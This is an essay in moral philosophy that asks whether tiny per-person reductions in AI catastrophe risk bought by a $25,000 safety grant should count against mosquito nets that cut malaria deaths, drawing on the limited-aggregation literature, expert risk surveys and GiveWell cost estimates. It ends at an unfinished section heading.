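# Tiny per-person risk reductions from AI safety work and the relevance of small claims

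## Claims, aggregation and relevance

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up benefits and harms to different people to decide what to do. Almost everyone accepts some aggregation. If a lifeboat can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers both, most people would steer for the rock with five swimmers rather than the rock with one. Philosophers disagree about how far to aggregate, particularly about whether a huge number of tiny benefits can outweigh one large benefit to somebody else. Limited aggregation is the view that small claims don't count when they compete with a much stronger claim.

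The dispute bears on spending for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, meaning research and policy work intended to lower the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could kill nearly everyone, so making it slightly less likely slightly benefits every living person. Suppose a donor has $25,000 and two options. The AI grant pays for safety work that lowers the risk of death for each of 8.3 billion people by one in a billion. The net grant pays for mosquito nets for 7,500 people in a malarial region and lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,500. These figures are hypothetical, and how closely real grants match them depends on contested estimates.

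Adding up the risk reductions over everyone affected gives the expected deaths averted, which are 8.3 for the AI grant and 5 for the net grant. A donor who goes by these totals picks the AI grant. But the 8.3 is the sum of 8.3 billion individual benefits, each about 670,000 times smaller than a net recipient's. If benefits that small don't count against a net recipient's claim, the AI grant's total is zero and the net grant is better. This would still be true if ten times as many people each received the same one-in-a-billion benefit, even though the expected deaths averted would rise to 83.

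Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, discusses a closely related choice. A philanthropist can either treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die, or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for a hundred million people, saving 50 lives in expectation. The $25,000 choice differs in an important way, because the people on the other side also face a fairly small risk rather than certain death.

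### Three views about adding claims

A claim is a person's moral call on an agent to choose the option that is better for that person. Some authors instead describe it as a complaint against the option that harms the person. On Curran's definition, anyone whose well-being would differ between the options has a claim. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain or lose and, on some accounts, the worse off they would otherwise be. This second factor might favour those who would receive nets, who are poorer than most of the world, but Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, sets it aside as a complication, and it matters little to the dispute over tiny risks. Two claims compete when no option satisfies both. With only $25,000 to spend, everyone's claim to the AI grant competes with every recipient's claim to a net.

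Full aggregation is the view that claims always add up across people, whatever their size. The best-known theory of this kind is utilitarianism, on which agents should produce the greatest total well-being. Voorhoeve (2015) points out in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that standard theories that give extra weight to the worse off also let enough headaches outweigh a death, though they require more headaches than utilitarianism does.

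Many people find that hard to accept. The most famous example is from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait. If each viewer's annoyance has some weight, however small, then with enough viewers the total exceeds Jones's pain, and the station should leave him there until the match ends. Most philosophers who discuss the case think it obvious that the station should free him at once. Bertram (2006) remarked in *Philosophers and the World Cup* that the passage fails as an appeal to common conviction, but he seems to have been an exception.

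Scanlon resisted adding up the viewers' losses because of contractualism, his theory of right and wrong. According to contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry explains that this stops many people from pooling lesser complaints to defeat one person's weightier complaint. Each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. Much of the literature on aggregation and risk works within this theory or borrows its vocabulary, including the term "complaint".

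Taken strictly, this reasoning rules out aggregation, because an agent compares claims one against one and satisfies the strongest. That handles the Jones case but has trouble with the swimmers. Each of the five has the same objection to drowning as the one, and none of them can cite the deaths of the other four, since those deaths don't happen to him. The natural verdict is therefore a coin toss. The view does even worse with unequal harms. Francis notes that it would have an agent save one person from breaking both legs rather than save a million people from each breaking one.

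Limited aggregation falls between these positions, as two choices illustrate. In the first, an agent can either save a young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent some number of cases of paraplegia. In the second, the alternative to saving the young adult is to spare some number of people a mild headache for a day. In each case, Voorhoeve asks whether the agent should help the many if there are enough of them. Full aggregation implies "yes" in both cases and no aggregation implies "no" in both, while limited aggregation implies "yes" for paraplegia and "no" for headaches.

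There is some evidence that other people share this pattern. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 respondents, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave the mixed answer, 31% said no number would be enough in either case, and 4% said some number would be enough in both. The sample probably over-represents people already interested in the question, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion, but it does show that the mixed answer appeals to more than the handful of philosophers who have defended it in print.

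All of this concerns what an agent ought to do, not which outcome is better. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, grants for the sake of argument that many headaches can together be worse than a death, but denies that this settles whether to let one person die to prevent them. So a limited aggregationist can agree that the AI grant does more good in expectation and still hold that the donor ought to buy the nets.

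### The relevance procedure

What limited aggregation needs is a rule for when numbers count. The usual answer is relevance: a weaker claim counts only if it is strong enough, beside the strongest claim that competes with it, to be relevant to it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. As a procedure it runs roughly like this:

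1. List everyone whose well-being depends on the choice, with the strength of each person's claim.
2. For each claim, find the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. Drop every claim that is too weak beside that competitor.
4. Add up the strengths of the claims that remain on each side, and choose the side with the larger total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against paraplegia 40, and a claim against a day's mild headache 0.001. If the relevance threshold is one tenth, a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, so claims weaker than 10 do not count when they compete with a claim against death.

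A claim against paraplegia has a strength of 40, which is enough for the procedure to count it. Two such claims add up to 80, which is less than 100, so the agent should save the life. Five add up to 200, so the agent should prevent the paraplegias. If the alternative is instead to cure a billion headaches, those claims add up to a million, ten thousand times the strength of the claim against death, and under full aggregation the agent should cure the headaches. The procedure excludes every headache claim at step 3, which leaves nothing to weigh against the claim of 100, so the agent should save the life.

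Whether a claim is relevant depends on the claims it competes with, so headaches can count in some choices. If the strongest competing claim is one person's full-day headache, with a strength of 0.001, then half-day headaches with a strength of 0.0005 each are half as strong and easily count as relevant. The agent should relieve three of them rather than the one full-day headache. Kelleher makes the same point with hour-long and half-hour headaches. In the donor's choice, the strongest claim comes from someone with a 1-in-1,500 stake in survival. A one-in-a-billion stake might be irrelevant to a certain death but not obviously irrelevant to a 1-in-1,500 stake.

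The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary. A claim of strength 10 counts in full and a claim of strength 9.9 counts for nothing, so when billions of people have equally weak claims, a small change in the threshold can take their combined weight from decisive to zero. The procedure doesn't explain why a claim should be too small to count, so it needs a separate test for that.

Scanlon now also uses relevance to explain the case of Jones. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that it was a mistake to deal with such cases by barring aggregation altogether. In his revised account, a person who wants to reject a principle must consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, and those reasons add up if they are relevant to the decision. He thinks relevance depends on more than size. If the station had sold its viewers an uninterrupted match, they would have a complaint about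 a broken assurance as well as a lost quarter of an hour. Scanlon thinks Jones's pain cancels the station's obligation to keep that assurance, which leaves no obligations to add up, however many people are watching. The number of viewers would still matter if the station wanted to go off air for routine maintenance.

That makes relevance depend partly on the agent's relationship to the people affected. The donor with $25,000 has promised nothing to anyone on either side, so relevance in that case must depend mostly on the size of the claims. Scanlon says he has no general account of when a consideration is relevant, and knows of no satisfactory account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

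### Reasons for limiting the sum

Defenders of limited aggregation usually offer two reasons beyond the cases themselves. One is the separateness of persons, which John Rawls made central to the criticism of utilitarianism. Losses to different people do not add up to a loss for any single person. If a million viewers each miss fifteen minutes of football, no one misses fifteen million minutes. As Steuwer (2021) puts the objection in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, utilitarians seem to treat all the benefits and burdens of an action as if they belonged to one entity. If no such entity exists, it is hard to see who has the combined complaint that is supposed to outweigh Jones's.

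The other reason is respect for the person with the most at stake. Frances Kamm argued in the 1990s that an agent who weighs headaches against someone's life fails to take seriously what that person stands to lose. Curran notes a disagreement about whether respect requires the agent to ignore the headaches altogether, or only not to leave the person to die because of them.

Taken alone, the separateness of persons would count against adding up any claims, including those that limited aggregationists are happy to add. No one person suffers five paraplegias, for example. Voorhoeve answers that separateness is only one of two legitimate demands. The equal value of each person's well-being gives a reason to treat five claims as five times as important as one, while the separateness of each life gives a reason to compare claims one pair at a time and favour the stronger. Under his principle, an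 agent should satisfy as much as possible in total without straying too far from what the one-to-one comparisons favour. The philosopher John Halstead has objected that this is ad hoc, a compromise designed to give the verdicts people already wanted. Voorhoeve replies that moral theorists always adjust principles and judgments about cases to fit each other, and that the principle also has a rationale of its own. Kelleher is more doubtful, and isn't certain that anything other than unshakeable intuition supports the idea that relevance is a real relation between harms.

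Mann (2026) nonetheless calls the view influential and defends a version of it as a middle ground. However, its verdicts are clearest in a narrow class of cases. Tomlin (2017) observes in *On limited aggregation* that in the standard examples, the agent can help only one of two groups, and everyone within a group has the same claim. Once a group contains claims of different strengths, it becomes unclear which claim sets the standard for relevance. The donor's choice fits the standard pattern almost exactly. The 7,500 are also among the 8.3 billion, so each of them has a one-in-a-billion interest in the AI grant, but this barely weakens their claim to a net.

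### Claims under risk

The donor's choice also differs from Voorhoeve's cases because he discusses only decisions under certainty, where the agent knows who will die and who will get a headache. The donor knows neither whether the catastrophe will happen nor which of the 7,500 would catch a fatal case of malaria. Francis points out that the procedure, as it stands, gives no useful verdict in such a case. It ties the strength of a claim to how badly the person would be harmed, which nobody knows under risk. The donor therefore needs a way to determine how strong the 8.3 billion claims are before asking whether they are relevant.

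One of two standard ways to measure a person's claim is the ex ante view, on which the claim depends on how the choice changes that person's own prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each of the 8.3 billion people then has a claim to a one-in-a-billion better chance of survival, and each person who receives a net has a claim to a 1-in-1,500 better chance.

The ex post view measures claims by the harms that people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever they turn out to be. The claim for the net grant belongs to someone like "the person who dies of malaria for want of a net", who stands to lose a whole life. However, many versions of the view discount such a claim when it is unlikely that anyone will suffer the harm.

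## How much one grant changes one person's risk

The donor's choice assumes that $25,000 lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in a billion if it goes to AI safety, or by 1 in 1,500 if it goes to nets. The net figure is close to what charity evaluators estimate from trials and household surveys. The AI figure is a guess, and estimates from simple models vary by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Baseline risk and risk reduction

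A person's baseline risk is their chance of dying in the catastrophe if the donor doesn't make the grant. The risk reduction is the amount by which the grant lowers that chance. The strength of a person's claim depends on the risk reduction, but people often confuse this with baseline risk because the usual argument for AI safety spending starts with how dangerous AI might be.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the grant, and let d be the chance that a particular person would die if it happened. That person's baseline risk is p × d. If the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by x, their risk falls to (p − x) × d. The grant therefore reduces their risk by x × d, which does not depend on p.

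For example, suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, so that d is 1, and x is one in a billion. The grant would lower someone's risk from 10% to 9.9999999%, or from 1% to 0.9999999%. The gain is the same in either case, so on this measure the claims are equally strong.

Multiplying x × d by the number of people gives the expected deaths averted. If x × d is one in a billion, that is 8.3 deaths among 8.3 billion people. If a catastrophe would kill a random tenth of humanity, d is one tenth, and the grant would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by ten in a billion to give each person the same one-in-a-billion benefit.

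In reality d differs between people, since an 80-year-old may well die of something else before any catastrophe arrives. People also lose different numbers of years by dying. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an early attempt to value such work by its benefits to people already alive, takes the average age as 38 and life expectancy as 70.5, so the average person would lose about 32.5 years. A small child who dies of malaria loses perhaps twice that. If the strength of a claim depends on years of life lost, this only about doubles the gap between the two sides, which is already a factor of about 670,000.

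Baseline risk affects the risk reduction indirectly. A project that would remove a fixed fraction of the risk removes ten times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Baseline risk also sets a ceiling, since no grant can remove more risk than there is. So estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are still useful to the donor, though they don't determine how strong anyone's claim is.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

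Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, asking several differently worded questions about extinction. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, but thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls.

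The question gives no date, and it counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Humanity could lose control of its future without anyone dying early, so a 5% answer doesn't mean a 5% chance of death for a person alive today.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University who answered a version of the same question before the event began. The figure is poor evidence about the risk itself, because these people had chosen to attend and the organisers had changed the question slightly and offered ranges to choose from.

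*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more useful forecasts, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The panel counted an AI-related event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

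| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This definition counts deaths, and the forecasts for it are dated. The 2050 row is probably the most relevant to the claims of people now alive, many of whom will have died of other causes by 2100. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the slow median forecast would imply a baseline risk of about 0.1% per person by 2050. If it killed everybody, the rapid median forecast would imply about 5%. Many of the experts would put the risk outside that range.

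Looser definitions of catastrophe produce much higher numbers. The same experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Such an outcome could be a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about one person in 8,300 worldwide, so a 10% chance of that many deaths gives the average person about a 1 in 83,000 risk of dying.

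### Whether a large baseline strengthens the claim

Someone might still object that a person facing a 5% chance of death is in serious danger, and that it seems perverse to call their claim weak. Curran faces a form of this objection. The people in the philanthropist's example have only a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe, but many of the dangers that worry longtermists, who want to give priority to the far future, may be much more likely.

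Curran replies that the claims are weak because the intervention can lower the risk only slightly, and that they would be just as weak if the baseline were higher. Halving a one-in-a-million risk lowers it by five in ten million, and lowering a 5% risk by five in ten million benefits each person by the same amount.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, the charity evaluator's assessment of a grant for mosquito nets, puts the malaria death rate for under-fives in the Nigerian areas concerned at about 0.68% a year. An adult in London could face a greater risk from AI over the next 25 years than a Nigerian toddler faces from malaria this year, and still have a far weaker claim on the donor's money, because $25,000 can greatly reduce the toddler's risk but barely change the adult's.

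Curran allows two exceptions. First, some ways of helping future people, such as leaving money in trust, might be fairly certain to work, and then the claims wouldn't be weak. Second, people who face a high risk might count as badly off in expectation and so have weightier claims. This second exception makes little difference to the donor's choice. Even if everyone's claim to the AI grant had twice the weight, each would still be over 300,000 times weaker than a net recipient's, and the net recipients are badly off too.

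Curran's reply relies on the idea that nobody can control the far future with much certainty. That applies better to people living in a thousand years than to people who might die in 2040. A government that could shut down a dangerous project next year might greatly lower everyone's risk. People's claims to the AI grant are weak mainly because $25,000 is small relative to the problem, so a larger sum or an unusually good opportunity could make their claims stronger.

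Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that contractualists should generally prefer charities like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys mosquito nets, to work on preventing extinction. But it concedes that they should prefer AI work if the chance of extinction from AI is high enough and a donor can make a large enough difference. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people should think these conditions hold, partly because estimates of near-term extinction risk differ so much. It also mentions a common assumption that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000.

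A reduction of 1 in 10,000 would be very large for this purpose, giving every living person a claim about a seventh as strong as a net recipient's. But at the rate assumed for the AI grant, a reduction that size costs $2.5 billion, so only a whole programme of work could achieve it. It is disputed whether a donor should assess one grant separately from the programme it belongs to.

### What AI safety money buys

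Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety spending removes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of possible methods, classes randomised trials as impossible. An ideal trial would compare how often catastrophes happened in many worlds with the funding and many without it. Researchers could instead measure an intermediate outcome, such as whether lobbying gets a law passed, but according to the review, most projects of this kind are too few in number to support statistical conclusions. The review treats fellowships as a partial exception, because an evaluator can pool several cohorts. Even then, the evaluator learns how many fellows took up safety work but still has to guess how much that work reduces anyone's risk.

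The alternative is to build a model out of guesses. One set comes from *microdooms averted by working on ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. The post gives several answers to the question of how many microdooms one extra career in AI safety would avert:

- In the linear model, growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower existential risk by ten percentage points, with each person contributing equally. Ten points shared among 9,650 people is about 10 microdooms each.
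- In a model with diminishing returns, early recruits do more than later ones, and one extra career averts 49.
- A third model assumes that a few people account for most of the impact. Its estimates run from 14 microdooms for someone at the 10th percentile to 31 at the median and 269 at the 90th.

The post calls its models extremely naive and simple, and they assume an existential risk from AI above 20%, more than four times the median answer in the 2023 survey.

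To convert these figures to dollars, suppose a career costs $5 million, or 25 years at $200,000 a year including overheads. Then $25,000 pays for one two-hundredth of a career, and the linear model's 10 microdooms per career become 0.05 microdooms, or 50 in a billion. If every existential catastrophe killed everyone, that would be each person's risk reduction, fifty times the one in a billion used in the donor's choice.

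These results depend on the first guess, that 9,650 extra people would lower the risk by ten percentage points. If they lowered it by only a tenth of a point, the same $25,000 would buy a reduction of about 0.5 in a billion. The model provides no way to tell which figure is right.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending is justified from the value people place on their own lives. He uses a figure of $100,000 for what a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. At the same rate, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent to each person, or $83 million across 8.3 billion people, although most of the world could not afford to pay at a rich country's rate.

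In his model, money reduces risk much less than in the LessWrong post. In the baseline version, the risk of extinction is 1%, and spending a year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. If that is US GDP, about $30 trillion, then $25,000 buys a reduction of about 0.002 in a billion. The first dollars would reduce risk slightly more than this average, because returns diminish. The recommendation to spend heavily depends partly on valuing a life at $10 million, around 2,000 times what GiveWell thinks it costs to avert a death from malaria.

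| Estimate | Risk reduction per person for $25,000 | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline version | 0.002 in a billion | 0.02 |
| Figure assumed for the AI grant | 1 in a billion | 8.3 |
| LessWrong post, linear model | 50 in a billion | about 400 |
| LessWrong post, diminishing returns | 245 in a billion | about 2,000 |
| LessWrong post, 10th to 90th percentile person | 70 to 1,345 in a billion | about 600 to 11,000 |

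The conversions overstate the reduction because they assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, and some existential catastrophes wouldn't. I would not read the table as a range that probably contains the true figure. The key numbers in both Jones and the LessWrong post are judgments, and a funder who judged differently could get an answer outside the range.

A grant might also raise the risk. A safety team could publish a technique that helps developers build more powerful systems sooner, or a clumsy campaign could discredit a rule that would otherwise have passed. On the ex ante view, each person's claim depends on the average over these possibilities. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of lowering everyone's risk by three in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by two in a billion. The expected reduction is 1.8 minus 0.8, or one in a billion. If the two chances were reversed, the average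 would be zero and nobody would have a claim to the grant. With slightly worse odds, 8.3 billion people would each have a tiny claim against it. If a project's effects are hard to trace, the donor may not know whether its expected effect is positive, zero or negative, and getting the sign wrong is a worse mistake than getting the size wrong by a factor of ten.

### What nets buy

Estimates for nets start from much better evidence. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) relies on a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell adjusts that figure for insecticide resistance, wear, and people who would have got a net anyway.

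GiveWell estimates that a million dollars spent on nets in part of Nigeria reaches about 49,500 children under five. About 22% of them would have slept under a net without the campaign, which leaves about 38,500 who gain protection, for an average of 1.2 years. Without that protection, 0.68% of the children would die each year from malaria or its indirect effects, and the nets prevent 55% of those deaths. Multiplying these figures gives about 170 deaths averted, or a reduction in risk of about 1 in 225 for each additional child who sleeps under a net. After counting older people and making further adjustments, GiveWell puts the cost at roughly $4,300 per life saved.

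Other recent figures are similar. In 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, for malaria nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). According to *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the grant should avert about 67,000 deaths, which works out at about $4,100 each. The full cost is higher because the Global Fund, an international health funder, is expected to pay for most of the distribution. Across all its malaria grants, GiveWell estimates over 200,000 deaths averted for over $1 billion, or about $5,000 each. Its 2023 report gave a range of $3,000 to $8,000 depending on the location.

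At $5,000 per death, $25,000 averts five deaths. The donor's choice also assumes 7,500 recipients, or $3.33 each, which looks about right. GiveWell puts the cost of buying and delivering a net at under $5. With 1.8 people to a net, that is up to $2.80 for each person a net could cover. GiveWell also estimates that households use only 63% of the nets they receive, so the cost is up to about $4.40 for each person who actually sleeps under one. The Against Malaria Foundation tells donors that a net costs $2 and protects two people, which would stretch $25,000 to 25,000 people, but the $2 covers only the purchase.

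We can check the 1 in 1,500 figure against whole grants in the same way. GiveWell expected its $96 million grant of December 2024 to pay for 35 million nets and avert about 27,000 deaths. Those nets could cover 63 million people, or one death averted for every 2,300 people. Among the 40 million or so who would use them, the grant would avert one death for every 1,500. The DRC grant should lead to 46 million nets that nobody would otherwise have distributed, enough for 83 million people, or one death averted for every 1,240 people. So 1 in 1,500 is a fair average.

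This is an average over people with very different risks. Of the 27,000 deaths in the 2024 estimate, 17,000 (63%) were among children under five. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* cites World Health Organization figures according to which under-fives account for about 76% of malaria deaths in the WHO's African region, though they make up only about 17% of the population in a country like Uganda. If 17% of the 7,500 recipients are under five and 63% of the averted deaths are among them, each of these 1,275 children gets a risk reduction of about 1 in 400, and each of the other 6,225 people gets about 1 in 3,400. The strongest claims to the net grant are therefore nearly four times as strong as the average suggests, if the donor can tell whose they are. Donors usually can't say in advance who will receive the nets, and it is disputed whether that weakens the claims.

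The estimates are still uncertain. For Nigeria, GiveWell's middle range for the death rate from malaria among under-fives runs from 0.34% to 1.02% a year. At the lower rate, the same money would avert about half as many of their deaths as at the central estimate of 0.68%. GiveWell also compared children in the DRC born after their province's net campaign with children born in the same province just before it. Those born in the year after a campaign had a death rate 1.3 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so this comparison alone can't rule out no effect. The evidence for nets comes mainly from the trials, though the DRC estimate is in the same direction as their results.

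### The break-even

The donor can use these figures to test any AI grant. If nets avert a death for $5,000, an AI grant of $25,000 has to avert five deaths in expectation to match them. Across 8.3 billion people, that means reducing each person's risk of death by about 0.6 in a billion. The AI grant averts more deaths in expectation than the nets only if it reduces risk by more than that.

The break-even risk reduction depends on how much it costs to avert a death with nets. To match nets, the AI grant needs to lower each person's risk by only about 0.4 in a billion if nets cost $8,000 per death averted, and by about 0.7 in a billion if they cost $4,100. At $3,000, the nets avert 8.3 deaths, the same number assumed for the AI grant. At $5,000, spending about $4.1 billion to lower the chance of human extinction by one basis point would avert as many expected deaths among people now alive as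 spending it on nets.

Jones's baseline version fails this test by a factor of about 300, while the LessWrong models pass it by factors of 80 to over 2,000. So the donor can't be confident that the AI grant averts more deaths, and anyone who accepts full aggregation has to decide which guesses to trust.

The comparison between individual claims is much less sensitive to those guesses. The most generous figure in the table, 1,345 in a billion, assumes that the money pays for someone at the 90th percentile of impact. The AI grant would then avert about 11,000 deaths in expectation, and the nets would avert five. Yet each person's risk would fall by about 1 in 740,000, a reduction still some 500 times smaller than the average net recipient's and over 1,800 times smaller than a small child's. A limited aggregationist who thinks that a claim 500 times weaker than a competing one is too small to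 count would still have to choose the nets.

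## Tests for when a claim is too small to count

Limited aggregationists need to justify where they place the relevance threshold. They usually appeal either to what people are allowed to refuse to do for a stranger or to respect for whoever has the most to lose.

### The limits of self-concern

Most people think it is permissible, within limits, to care more about their own lives than about a stranger's. Voorhoeve bases his account of relevance on those limits. Suppose someone is about to become paraplegic, a stranger is dying of an illness, and the first person can pay for only one cure. Paying for the stranger's cure would be admirable, but it isn't a duty. If the first person faced only a headache, it would be wrong to buy painkillers instead of the stranger's cure.

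Voorhoeve applies the same limits when an agent has to choose between other people's claims. The agent imagines being each claimant in turn, with as much self-concern and as little concern for strangers as morality allows. A claim is relevant if, from that perspective, the claimant would put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, reduces this to whether the weaker claimant would be permitted to satisfy their own claim and leave the stranger's unsatisfied.

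Someone facing paraplegia and someone facing death can each fairly insist on being helped. No choice does justice to both, so Voorhoeve thinks the agent should consider how many people are on each side. Headaches create no such conflict, because even someone as selfish as morality permits would put a dying person's life before relief from their own headache.

Van Gils calls this an ingenious reply to the charge that any threshold is arbitrary. People have views about how selfish they may be that don't depend on any theory of aggregation, but those views are imprecise. Scanlon holds that if you can prevent something very bad at a slight or even moderate cost to yourself, it is wrong not to. If losing a finger is a moderate cost, a claim to keep a finger is irrelevant to a claim to stay alive. If it is more than moderate, enough fingers might outweigh a life. A one-in-a-billion risk of death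 is a slight cost on any reading.

### The Sacrifice Test

Curran's Sacrifice Test extends Voorhoeve's idea to risk. Suppose Ann can spare a stranger some harm by suffering a smaller harm herself. Under this test, a claim against the smaller harm is relevant to a claim against the larger one only if Ann would be permitted to refuse.

The words "only if" make this a necessary condition. A claim that fails the test is irrelevant, but one that passes may still be irrelevant for some other reason. So the test could exclude the 8.3 billion claims to the AI grant, but passing it would not establish that they count. Voorhoeve's own criterion is both necessary and sufficient, so on his account a claim that passes is relevant.

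Curran tests small risks with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably die if he does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor. Harry can't see any vehicles, but if he crosses there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that he would be wrong not to cross.

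She uses the case against the philanthropist who can either treat ten dying patients or fund AI research that slightly lowers the risk to a hundred million people. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare someone else the larger.
2. Harry may not refuse to run a tiny risk of death to save a child who will probably die.
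3. So claims against tiny risks of death are not relevant to claims against large risks of death.
4. Each of the hundred million has a claim against a tiny risk, and each of the ten patients has a claim against near-certain death.
5. Limited aggregationists count only relevant claims, so they must treat the patients, however many people the research would protect.

The step from Harry to tiny risks in general (3) depends on how dangerous his road is, and Curran gives no figure. Her philanthropist would lower each person's risk by five in ten million. If crossing the road carried a smaller risk than that, Harry's duty to cross would not show that he must also accept a risk of that size. This gap hardly matters for the AI grant, which lowers each person's risk by one in a billion, because crossing any fairly dangerous road almost certainly carries a greater risk than that.

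### Half a mile by car

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, put the risk of death at about one in a million for every 500 miles of driving or 35 miles of cycling, according to the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. At those rates, driving half a mile or cycling about 60 yards carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

If a stranger will certainly die unless someone drives half a mile to help, the risk of a crash is no excuse for staying at home. The donor's choice is harder to judge, because a net lowers each recipient's risk of dying by only 1 in 1,500, which is the risk of driving about 333,000 miles. Suppose a stranger half a mile away has run out of a medicine that lowers their risk of dying by the same amount, and you have some to spare. You might refuse because you are busy, or because strangers would never stop asking. But it would be absurd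 to refuse because you might die on the way. The test concerns only the danger, so the inconvenience should be set aside, though it is a much greater burden than the danger and probably affects people's reactions.

A one-in-a-billion claim fails the Sacrifice Test against a certain death and, it seems, against a 1-in-1,500 risk too. The answer is less clear if we use the most generous estimate, that $25,000 of safety work lowers each person's risk by 1,345 in a billion. That is the risk of driving about 670 miles, and many people would say you don't have to accept it to lower a stranger's risk by 1 in 1,500. If they are right, the claims to a very effective AI safety grant would pass the test, and a limited aggregationist would need some other reason to ignore them.

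### Respect for the person with most at stake

Frances Kamm's idea that weighing trivial harms against a life is disrespectful suggests a different test, on which a claim is irrelevant if counting it would disrespect the person with the strongest competing claim. Curran thinks claims based on tiny risks are irrelevant on this test. She argues that if the agent looks only at each person's chances, weighing minuscule risks against somebody's large risk does not take seriously how much that person stands to lose. She also appeals to the separateness of persons, since nobody will ever experience the sum of the tiny changes in people's prospects.

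Francis, however, holds that small chances of death pass the disrespect test. The donor's choice shows how philosophers can apply the same test and disagree. The donor would have to tell a net recipient, "I left you with a 1-in-1,500 greater chance of dying so that everyone else's chance could be one in a billion lower." Some will find that insulting, while others will find it a reasonable explanation from someone trying to avert as many deaths as possible.

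In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé attribute the impasse to the fact that, as they see it, calling a choice disrespectful describes the judgment that it is wrong without explaining it. They discuss a case of Kamm's in which an agent can save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think the agent should toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé's explanation is that a fair procedure would give each person whose life is at stake a 50% chance of living, and that choosing on the basis of the sore throat would take that chance from one of them for something that could never outweigh it.

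Bourguignon and Mossé then ask what happens when the chance is much smaller. Suppose an agent can save only one of a billion people, and saving one particular person would also cure a sore throat. A fair lottery would give each of them a one-in-a-billion chance of living, the same size as the benefit from the AI grant. On one view, a claim to a chance weakens as the chance shrinks, so with enough people the sore throat may determine whom to save. Bourguignon and Mossé say this fits naturally with the ex ante view of claims. On the other view, a fair chance of living keeps significant weight however small it is. They leave the choice between these views open. A donor who takes the second view has some reason to doubt that a one-in-a-billion chance of survival is trivial, though a claim to fair treatment may matter more than the chance itself.

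If small chances have only small value, the AI claims look weak. As a rough illustration, Kelleher assumes that people are indifferent between lowering their risk of death by one in 10 million and curing a short but unpleasant headache. At that rate, the AI grant is worth about a hundredth of a headache to each person.

### Ratio, gap or kind of harm

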